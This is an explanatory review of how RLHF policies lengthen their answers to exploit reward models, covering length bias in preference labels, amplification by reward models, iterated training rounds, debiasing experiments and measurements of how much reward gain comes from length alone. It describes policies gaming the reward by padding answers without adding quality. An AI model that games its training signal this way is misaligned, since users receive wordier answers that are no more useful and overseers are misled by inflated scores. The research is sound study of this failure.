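# Response length as a case of reward exploitation across repeated reward-model training

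## Reward models, training rounds and the growth of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and the language model then trains to produce answers that score well. The method became standard for chat assistants because most people can tell which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer.

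Language models usually write longer answers after this training. Some of the extra length is useful to the reader, but some is there only because length raises the score. This padding is a convenient case study of a wider problem, which is that training can raise the score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. Many developers also repeat the process, collecting new judgements, rebuilding the scoring model and training again. It is not obvious whether this repetition reduces the padding or adds to it.

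### One pass through the loop

Developers start with a language model they have already fine-tuned on example answers, called the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. They then train a copy of it, called the policy in reinforcement learning, to increase the score.

The policy first generates several answers to each prompt, and raters compare them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its raters chose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, which came from the current policy, the SFT model, the people who wrote the posts and several baselines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's sibling of ChatGPT, for which raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This gathers labels quickly, because a ranking of nine answers contains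 36 pairs. The labelled pairs make up the preference data. The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), which describes an early Anthropic assistant, reports that researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 per cent.

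The scoring model, or reward model, is typically a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a whole answer. It learns from the preference data by minimising a loss that goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 model of paired comparisons:

L = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer the rater preferred, y⁻ the other answer, and r(x, y) the score of answer y. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead 73 per cent, and a two-point lead 88 per cent. E is the average over the preference data. Before averaging, a pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the preferred answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point.

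This formula uses only the difference in score between answers to the same prompt, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also does not include why a rater preferred an answer. The model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the label, including length wherever raters prefer longer answers more often than shorter ones.

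With the reward model in place, raters drop out of the process. The policy answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The quantity that the policy trains to maximise is the score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy produces answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the same probability under the SFT model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to give a certain answer, the logarithm is 2.3 and the penalty is 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler or KL distance between policy and SFT model, in units called nats. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty.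 It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers near those on which the reward model trained.

The KL penalty is a weak limit on length. Suppose that a policy gave only the longest tenth of the answers that the SFT model would have given, and was otherwise unchanged. Its KL distance from the SFT model would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Bai and colleagues set the coefficient at 0.001, so the penalty would be about 0.002 points of reward. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 0.04 as their standard setting in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF, and the penalty would then be about 0.09 points. If the reward model scored the longer answers even a tenth of a point higher, the gain would exceed the penalty at either setting.

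### Why laboratories repeat it

The first reward model trains on answers from the SFT model and a few other sources. It then scores answers from a policy that optimisation steadily moves away from the SFT model and towards the region of high scores, where the preference data is least informative. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe this as a distribution shift, because the reward model is scoring data unlike its training data. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, attribute the resulting errors to the small amount of feedback that any project can collect, from which the model must generalise to answers it never trained on.

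Bai and colleagues measured the effect by splitting their preference data into halves and training a separate reward model on each. They then optimised policies against one model and used the other only to check. The two models' scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model that supplied the reward gave higher scores than the other. The test probably understates the problem, since two reward models trained on the same kind of data can share a fault, as Bai and colleagues acknowledged. A bias towards length is a likely example. If raters in both halves leaned towards long answers, both models would score padding highly and the check would not detect it.

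This failure is called overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while quality as judged by humans levels off or falls. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that help no more than shorter ones.

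The usual remedy is to collect new labels from raters on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. Each such cycle is called a round. Stiennon and colleagues noted that their steps could be repeated, as did the InstructGPT paper, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from SFT models. Bai and colleagues ran rounds roughly weekly for about five weeks, each time training new reward models and policies on a mixture of old and new comparisons. They reasoned that a policy optimised for high scores would supply the high-scoring answers that the preference data lacked.

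A controlled experiment compared two training runs with the same settings and preference datasets of the same size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from the starting model, while the other drew equally on the starting model, answers selected by an early reward model, and policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come from the quantity of data alone. But crowdworkers had also labeled the training data, so if they favored long answers, greater length would have counted as improvement.

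A reward model can become much less accurate from one month to the next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model at Meta. A reward model with training data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with raters on 72.5 per cent of pairs from that month's batch of finished conversations, but on only 57.2 per cent of pairs from the October batch, where guessing would give 50. A reward model that also trained on the October batch reached 72.1 per cent on that batch. Some of the drop may reflect changes in what users were asking for, since the conversations changed along with the policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats full retraining as unavoidable for reward models of this kind, because the scores that fit best depend on which answers the raters were comparing.

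Wolf and colleagues identify three decisions about what one round carries over to the next: whether the reward model trains on all the labels so far or only some, whether the policy is optimised against the newest reward model or an average of old and new, and whether the policy starts again from the SFT model or continues from the previous round. The last decision matters a good deal for length, because the long answers of earlier rounds can influence a policy that starts again only through the preference data and the reward models trained on it. Developers can also keep old policies in the data on purpose. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers sampled from both the new version and its predecessor when they collected the next set of labels. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a trade-off in how often to update, since shorter intervals bring larger gains but every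 update requires training new models.

### Three kinds of length growth

Researchers use "length growth" and "iteration" for several different things, and a graph of average length against "iteration" could show any of them.

Within a run, the reward model stays fixed while answers lengthen and the policy's KL distance from the SFT model rises. Singhal and colleagues observed this in all three settings they studied, and others have documented it well.

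To measure growth over rounds, researchers compare the policies at the end of each round, each optimised against a reward model that developers have retrained on new labels. Raters who now see two long answers side by side may start to penalise padding, or they may pick the longer one again. There is much less evidence on this kind of growth. The simulations by Wolf and colleagues belong in this category because the reward model is retrained in every round, even though a single large model stands in for the raters throughout.

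Growth in answer length under a fixed reward model outwardly resembles growth across rounds of reward-model training. In the *LIRE* (2024) algorithm, for example, the policy repeatedly generates answers and trains on them, but the same unchanged reward model scores every batch. Because no new human judgements are added, the procedure is more like one long run than a series of rounds. If answers lengthen, that is evidence about prolonged optimisation, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the reward model had been retrained.

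To determine whether response length accumulates over repeated rounds of reward-model training, we need to understand how it grows within a single training run, since every round contains one. The text below focuses on growth within runs and across rounds, and covers growth under a fixed judge only for comparison.

### When longer is not better

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. One answer reads: "Six minutes from when the water boils, then cool it under the tap." Another reads: "Great question! Timing is key to a good boiled egg. For a soft yolk, boil it for six minutes from when the water boils, then cool it under the tap. Everyone's taste differs, so feel free to experiment!" The second is about three times as long but gives the cook nothing more to act on. If the reward model scores it higher, a policy can gain reward by padding. Length exploitation is this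 kind of gain in reward from longer answers without a matching gain in quality. If the extra words had explained that an egg straight from the fridge needs another minute, the longer answer would have been better and the higher score correct.

Growth in average length is therefore not enough to show exploitation without evidence that quality did not keep pace with length. Singhal and colleagues grant that optimising for length may be legitimate, since longer answers can be more informative.

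The padded egg answer can win for two reasons, which need different fixes. With rater bias, the raters themselves would choose the padded answer because it looks more thorough or friendlier, and the reward model accurately reproduces their preference. With reward-model error, the raters would choose the short answer if they saw the two together, but the reward model has wrongly generalised from cases in which the longer answer really was better. More labels on the policy's current answers should help with reward-model error. They may do nothing about rater bias, or may make matters worse by training the reward model to reproduce it more precisely.

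The distinction also limits what simulations can show. In a simulation, a large model replaces the raters, and its score, the gold reward, is used to measure true quality. If the gold model favours length, padding raises both the reward model's score and the gold reward, so there is no sign of overoptimisation.

### The early record

Policies produced longer output from the start. Stiennon and colleagues kept only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, to limit the influence of length, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. The researchers treated length as a confounding factor because part of a summariser's task is to find the right balance between brevity and coverage.

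The best-known acknowledgement of the problem is in the November 2022 post that introduced ChatGPT, where OpenAI (2022) listed among the model's limitations that it was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases. OpenAI attributed this partly to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and partly to over-optimisation, in which a model is trained too hard on an imperfect score. It described over-optimisation as well known, citing the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues and a 2022 study of reward-model overoptimisation by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

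The post gives no measurements to support this diagnosis and does not estimate how much each cause contributed. It says that OpenAI had performed "several iterations" of collecting comparisons, training reward models and optimising the policy, so ChatGPT had already been through repeated training when it was released. But the post does not report the length of answers after each iteration, so readers cannot tell whether the verbosity grew over successive iterations or was already present after the first.

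## How a preference for length enters the labels and the reward model

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's verbosity partly to a preference for longer answers among the people who compared them. Singhal and colleagues counted how often the longer answer in a pair won in three sets of preference data. If length made no difference, it would win about 50 per cent of the time. It won 55.7 per cent of the time in WebGPT, a set of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. It won 59.6 per cent in Stack, which consists of technical answers from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes in place of a rater's choice, and 63.1 per cent in RLCD, a set of dialogues.

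This lean is mild, and it is largest in RLCD, which used no human raters. A language model wrote the RLCD answers, some under an instruction to be unhelpful, and the dataset automatically labels the helpful version as preferred. Its 63.1 per cent probably arises because helpful answers usually take more words than unhelpful ones, since a human taste for long answers cannot explain it.

Other human comparisons show a similar or smaller preference for longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters chose the longer answer in 58 per cent of test pairs from Anthropic's public preference data and the shorter one in 40 per cent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives average lengths of 956 characters for chosen answers and 940 for rejected ones, a difference of less than 2 per cent.

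The general public also tends to prefer longer answers. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 50,000 of these votes, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. But stronger models may also be wordier, so these averages don't separate the effect of length from the quality of the models.

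LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) uses a regression to predict each Chatbot Arena vote from the identity of the two models and four features of style, which are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large gap and 500 against 520 as a small one. The coefficient for length was 0.249, while those for formatting were between 0.019 and 0.031. LMSYS normalised the features, probably by dividing each by its standard deviation. If so, a length advantage of one standard deviation gives a model a 56 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent. Adjusting for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from sixth place to fifteenth.

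*Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic* (Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead found that the shorter answer won 57.9 per cent of votes. The regression deserves more weight, because this count is a side result in a study of conversation topics and the description of its data is puzzling. The paper dates the conversations to between April and August 2023, yet one of the most frequent models is a version of GPT-4 from November of that year. Still, voters reject long answers often enough that *BiasReducer* (2026) could draw a test set of 1,000 Arena pairs in which the loser was at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and had at least as much formatting.

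Many preference datasets take their labels from a language model instead of people, which may strengthen the preference for length. When GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of instruction-following, Zhang and colleagues found that the preferred answers were on average 36 per cent longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20 per cent in the human Arena votes. The gap was 13 per cent in UltraFeedback, whose labels average GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. These datasets contain different answers, so the comparison is rough.

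### From a mild imbalance to a strong correlation

A reward model can depend on length much more than its labels do. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and scored them. Within each group of eight, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Because all the answers in a group are to the same prompt, differences in how long an answer each prompt needs cannot explain these correlations. A correlation of 0.72 means that length accounts for about half of the variance in the scores.

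Part of the amplification follows from the task of prediction. The longer answer wins only 55.7 per cent of the time in WebGPT, but someone who could see only the lengths would guess most accurately by picking it every time. A reward model is in a similar position if it can extract little else from the text. The Bradley–Terry loss would then lead it to score the longer answer only about 0.23 points higher, the difference that corresponds to a 55.7 per cent chance of winning. If nothing else moves the scores much, that is enough to determine the ranking.

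This may be why the correlation does not track the imbalance in the labels. WebGPT has the most even labels and the highest correlation. Its reward model also learned the least beyond a preference for length. It agreed with 61.5 per cent of the labels, about six points more than always picking the longer answer would. On Stack, the reward model beat that rule by ten points. RLCD fits this explanation less well, because the reward model beat the rule by seventeen points there and its scores still followed length closely. Increasing the reward model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters improved accuracy only slightly.

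Reward models' errors can also amplify the preference for length. A reward model that Zhao and colleagues trained on Anthropic's data agreed with raters on 80 per cent of the pairs where the raters had chosen the longer answer, but on only 59 per cent of those where they had chosen the shorter one. The reward model therefore ranked the longer answer higher in about 64 per cent of pairs with unequal lengths, while raters chose it in 59 per cent. A reward model with the same overall accuracy, but with errors unrelated to length, would have weakened the preference, ranking the longer answer higher in only about 54 per cent.

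Whether raters prefer longer or shorter answers depends on what they are judging. A brief refusal, for example, is often the most harmless answer available. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons of harmlessness, the correlation with length was about −0.3, and optimising against that model did not lengthen the answers.

### Which pairs the reward model learns

To find out where the dependence on length comes from, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs of answers through training. They trained each reward model for five epochs, or passes through the data. After every epoch except the first, which was too noisy to use, they subtracted the other answer's score from the preferred answer's score. The average of these differences is the reward model's confidence on that pair. A large positive value means that the model scores the preferred answer well above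 the other, a value near zero means that it barely separates them, and a large negative value means that it scores the preferred answer well below the other.

Most pairs stayed near zero throughout. The researchers then sorted the pairs into bins by confidence and calculated the share in each bin where the longer answer had won. That share rose steadily with confidence. Where the reward model was confidently right, the longer answer had usually won. Where it was confidently wrong, the raters had chosen the shorter answer in the great majority of cases, and the reward model had ranked the longer one higher. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

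Singhal and colleagues concluded that a small number of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, may have a disproportionate influence because the reward model learns so little from the rest. The binned data alone cannot establish this, because any score that depends heavily on length will differ most between responses whose lengths differ most, whatever caused the dependence. In a further test, a reward model trained without the medium-confidence pairs showed the same pattern, which suggests that the remaining pairs are enough to produce it.

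A reward model can learn a formatting bias from very few pairs. Zhang and colleagues took a set of 71,600 comparisons, removed every pair that contained a list, and added a small number of pairs in which the two responses were identical except that the preferred one had list formatting. Without the added pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher in 51 per cent of test pairs. With added pairs equal to 0.14 per cent of the data, at most about 100 pairs, that share rose to 71.5 per cent, and with 0.7 per cent it rose to 77.5 per cent. For bold text, additions of 0.7 per cent raised the share from 57.5 to 88 per cent.

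These conditions were ideal for creating a bias because the added pairs differed only in format and no other pair in the data contradicted them. Length is harder to isolate because almost all pairs have a longer and a shorter answer, and the shorter one wins in thousands of them. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a bias toward a surface feature from very little data, but it does not show that a hundred pairs would produce the length correlations on WebGPT or RLCD.

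### Changing the data

If the dependence comes from the preference data, changing the data should reduce it. Singhal and colleagues tried three changes. For balancing, they grouped pairs by difference in length, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as it lost in each group. For augmentation, they added 25 per cent more pairs, matching the losing answer to a prompt with a random answer to another prompt and labelling the relevant one as the winner. For truncation, they kept only the low-confidence pairs, about half of the total, to see whether the easy pairs were the source of the bias.

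They then optimised policies against the new reward models with PPO. The win rates below show how often language-model judges preferred these policies' answers to those of a policy trained against the standard reward model.

| Dataset | Reward model | Accuracy | Length correlation | Policy's answer length (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
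| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| WebGPT | Augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT | Truncated | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack | Standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack | Truncated | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| RLCD | Standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
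| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Augmented | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD | Truncated | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

Balancing worked best on Stack. It removed the correlation, and the resulting policy won 57 per cent of comparisons while averaging 148 tokens per answer, fewer than the SFT model's 203. Any bias the judges have towards long answers would have counted against this policy. The result is good evidence that a reward model can learn useful features other than length when the data contain them.

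On WebGPT, by contrast, the balanced reward model was barely better than guessing. Balancing discards pairs, so some of that loss may be due to the smaller dataset rather than the removal of the length signal, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, even though length no longer predicted the label. This may be because equalising the lengths of winners and losers does not stop the reward model from learning another feature, such as the amount of detail, that still correlates with length in newly generated answers.

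Augmentation halved the correlation between score and length on WebGPT and slightly improved accuracy, although it was not designed to target length. The extra pairs teach the reward model to recognise whether an answer addresses the question, so its scores can depend on something other than length. This supports the idea that reward models rely on length partly because they lack other signals. The effect on policies was uneven. On RLCD, the policy's answers were longer than under the standard reward model and won only 44 per cent of comparisons.

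Truncation, which removes the easy pairs, tests the theory about them more directly, but the results support it only weakly. The correlation fell substantially on Stack but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, where confidence had followed length most closely. Truncation also reduced accuracy in every case. The easy pairs are therefore unlikely to be the only source of the bias.

### The shape of the length bias

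Zhao and colleagues estimated how reward changes across the full range of response lengths, because a single correlation coefficient does not show whether 50 extra words matter as much in a long answer as in a short one. They trained an ordinary reward model, then trained a small second network to predict its scores from length alone. Since that network received no text, it could learn only the part of the score that length predicts. In a final stage, they continued to train the reward model on the preference data while penalising any correlation between its scores and the second network's predictions. Training alternated between the two networks, eight steps at a time, so that the estimate of the bias kept up with the changing reward model.

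The curve of score against length was close to a straight line for short answers and flattened for medium-length ones. For long answers, the relationship became weak and erratic. A correction that assumes a straight line throughout would therefore remove too little of the bias among short answers and too much among long ones. The answers in the dataset also differ in content, so padding a long answer might still raise its score even though the curve flattens.

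The correction lowered the reward model's agreement with raters from 80 to 71 per cent on pairs where they had chosen the longer answer, and raised it from 59 to 67 per cent where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8 to 69.0 per cent, because raters chose the longer answer more often in the test data and a reward model that favours longer answers is therefore more accurate on it.

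### People and reward models on the same pairs

The fitted curve shows how scores vary with length, but not whether people would agree with those scores. Testing that requires people and reward models to judge the same pairs of responses, preferably pairs that differ in little except length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user.

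To study length, the researchers took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had a language model rewrite an answer to each in a wordier form. The model then rewrote the wordy version into a plainer one, so that both answers in the final pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these choices with those from four reward models and three language models used as judges.

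The reward models scored the wordier version higher 60.1 per cent of the time. Their preferences on length differed substantially from the human majority's, though less than on jargon and vagueness. Across all five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked features that the reward model scored highly. This is reward-model error rather than rater bias. Because both correlations are averages, they do not show how large the error is for length alone.

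The wordier answers also added some information. In the paper's example, the longer version of a one-sentence answer about exercise mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol levels, and a reader could reasonably prefer it.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the error by training on extra pairs in which the losing answer was an artificially exaggerated version of the original one. Disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement about length fell by only 3.4.

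### Current reward models

Several developers now select training data to prevent a bias towards length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works on five reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. The test used school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be lengthened and stay correct. Each problem had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a language model had lengthened from about 171 words to an average of 477. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

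None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, a 2023 model built on the language model DeBERTa, performed no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually picked it when it was long. Several of the newer ones were more likely to rank a wrong answer first when the correct one was long, so the effort to remove the bias toward length had apparently introduced the opposite bias.

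The newer biases are much weaker in ordinary use. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred general prompts, the within-prompt correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models. Singhal and colleagues used different prompts and answers, but the gap between 0.10 and their 0.55–0.72 is too large to dismiss. Training on preferences evidently does not always amplify a length bias strongly.

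Fein and colleagues could also reduce the bias without retraining. They computed the average difference between a reward model's internal activations on long and short correct answers, and removed that component from the activations before the model produced a score. On RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, this lowered DeBERTa's correlation with length from 0.611 to 0.067. For one of the newer models, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. That model's scores rose with length on the benchmark but had fallen with length in the mathematics test, so a single figure for its length bias would be misleading. Mean accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

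Other tests confirm that reward models vary in how much length affects their accuracy. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) divided an earlier benchmark, RewardBench, by whether the better answer was the longer one. The open model FsfairX was right on 95 per cent of pairs when the better answer was longer and 78 per cent when it was not. A model with 70 billion parameters scored 97 and 96 per cent. But on RM-Bench, which varies style more deliberately and counts formatting as well as length, the same model was right on 93 per cent of pairs when the better answer had the richer style and only 52 per cent when it had the plainer one.

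One of their examples concerns why leaves change colour in autumn. FsfairX scored a long, well-formatted answer that invents an "autumn hormone" at −3.031 and a short, correct answer at −3.047. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap gives the long answer only a 50.4 per cent chance of being preferred, but anyone who uses the reward model to choose between the two will still get the wrong one.

*PIKA* (2025) reports a milder result. A reward model choosing among five candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts picked the longest for 30.8 per cent of prompts, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

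### When a longer answer deserves its score

Longer answers are often better, and a reward model that ignored this would misjudge many of them. LMSYS acknowledged that its regression could not rule out a link between length and real quality. The two were also hard to separate in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers assessed legal work that a language model had produced at three intended levels of quality. In direct comparisons, the lawyers chose the version intended to be better 66.9 per cent of the time. The better versions were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to be longer than the better ones and obtained judgements on 300 such pairs.

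Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, so they took half of the drop in preference after the reversal as the contribution of length. By this measure, length accounts for about 66 per cent of the lawyers' original preference above chance. They caution that this may not be bias, because good legal work often has to cover exceptions and details, which takes space. The regenerated versions may also have contained more useful material than the ones they replaced, so the lawyers may have been partly responding to better content.

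Removing the influence of length altogether can therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues that tested data balancing and a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality. Both methods reduced the correlation with length, but they lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. A correction that varies with the prompt might avoid this. Some of the newer reward models fail in a similar way, ranking short wrong answers above long correct ones.

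The objection is right that neither labels that favor longer answers nor a correlation between length and reward-model scores proves a bias. It is weaker for pairs that people and reward models rank differently. It also concerns the answers in the preference data, where longer answers usually contain more content, but a policy can make its answers longer without adding content.

Replacing preference labels with a checklist does not remove the preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites work on rewards based on written criteria, in which criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to satisfy more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that require something to be absent. The policy's answers also grew longer during training.

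## How much of the gain from one training run is length

A policy can easily earn reward by writing longer answers if the reward model scores them highly, but the reward model may also score accurate or relevant answers highly. Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in a single training run came from longer answers.

They started with versions of Llama-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, that other developers had already fine-tuned on example answers. They trained these with PPO against the standard reward models for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. They used LoRA to fit the work onto two GPUs. LoRA leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A run lasted 150 to 200 steps of 64 answers each, or roughly 10,000 to 13,000 answers. Runs of up to 400 steps generally brought no further improvement.

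Answers became longer on all three datasets. Over 500 test prompts per dataset, the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Limits on answer length affected two of these averages. The evaluation cut answers off at 256 tokens, and the Stack average is at that limit, so nearly every Stack answer must have reached it. Some of the sample answers in the paper stop in mid-sentence. We don't know how long the Stack answers would have been without the limit. On WebGPT, the limit during training was only 156 tokens, so the reward model never scored anything beyond that point. Much of the text between 156 and 230 tokens is probably there because the policy had learned not to stop.

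### Comparing answers of similar length

To find out whether length was responsible for the rise in reward, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of about the same length. They sorted the answers of the SFT model and of the policy into buckets 20 tokens wide and took the difference in average score within each bucket. The weighted average of these differences is the non-length reward gain:

NRG = Σ_b (n_b / N) · ( r̄_b(policy) − r̄_b(SFT) )

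Here n_b is the number of answers from both models in bucket b, N is the total number of answers, and r̄_b is a model's average score in that bucket. The following invented example uses 100 answers from each model.

| Length (tokens) | SFT answers | SFT average score | Policy answers | Policy average score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | 60 | 0.0 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100–119 | 30 | 0.5 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
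| 120–139 | 10 | 1.0 | 60 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| All | 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

The average score rises by 0.55. The three buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 answers, so the non-length reward gain is (70 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.1 + 70 × 0.0) / 200 = 0.10, or 18 per cent of the total. The other 0.45 comes from half of the answers moving from the shortest bucket to the longest, where scores average 0.9 points higher.

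The choice of weights matters when the policy improves more at some lengths than at others. In this example, weighting by the SFT model's answers alone would give 0.15, and weighting by the policy's alone 0.05. Counting both, as Singhal and colleagues did, gives the midpoint, 0.10, when the two models supply equal numbers of answers.

Their results for the real policies were as follows.

| Dataset | Average length before and after (tokens) | Reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share |
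|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, answers of a given length scored hardly any better after training than before. The reward model's scores also followed length most closely on this dataset. On Stack, more than half of the gain remained with length held fixed, partly because the SFT model's answers were already close to the token limit and had little room to grow. With a higher limit, length might have accounted for more of the gain there.

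The 2 per cent figure is imprecise because few WebGPT answers after training were as short as the SFT model's, so only a small part of the data allowed a comparison at equal length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for policies trained with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The non-length share was then 15.1 per cent on WebGPT, 56.5 per cent on Stack and 19.1 per cent on RLCD. The reward figures are also somewhat uncertain. Average scores given elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10 for the standard runs, which differ from those in the table by roughly a fifth. Even so, most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD came with a shift to longer answers.

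Answers can also get longer because they contain more useful content. Suppose a policy learned to add a useful example to every answer, and the reward model scored answers with examples highly. Each answer would move up a length bucket or two, and the calculation would attribute almost all of the gain to length. The 98 per cent on WebGPT is therefore closer to an upper limit on padding's contribution than to an estimate of it.

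One of the paper's sample answers shows how hard it is to separate gains in quality from gains in length. The model had to choose which mixture a strong magnet will separate in a multiple-choice question. Before PPO, it answered with a single phrase, paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but it also wrongly explained that a magnetic force between the two metals pushes them apart, and it discussed every other option. The longer answer is better, but much of its length doesn't help the reader.

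### A reward for length alone

If the reward model contributes little besides a preference for length, a formula that measures only length should do about as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by running PPO with the reward model replaced by

R*(y) = 1 − | len(y)/L − 1 |

where len(y) is the number of tokens in answer y and L is a target length. An answer of exactly L tokens scores 1, and one that is half as long or one and a half times as long scores 0.5. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward was therefore for approaching a set length and not for unlimited growth, although on WebGPT the target coincided with the training limit, so that a longer answer always scored higher.

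They ran this experiment with and without the KL penalty. As a baseline without any training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. AlpacaFarm, a system that uses OpenAI models to imitate human annotators, then compared each set of answers with ordinary answers from the SFT model. The table gives each set's average length and the share of comparisons it won.

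| Answers from | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens, 50% | 203 tokens, 50% | 59 tokens, 50% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

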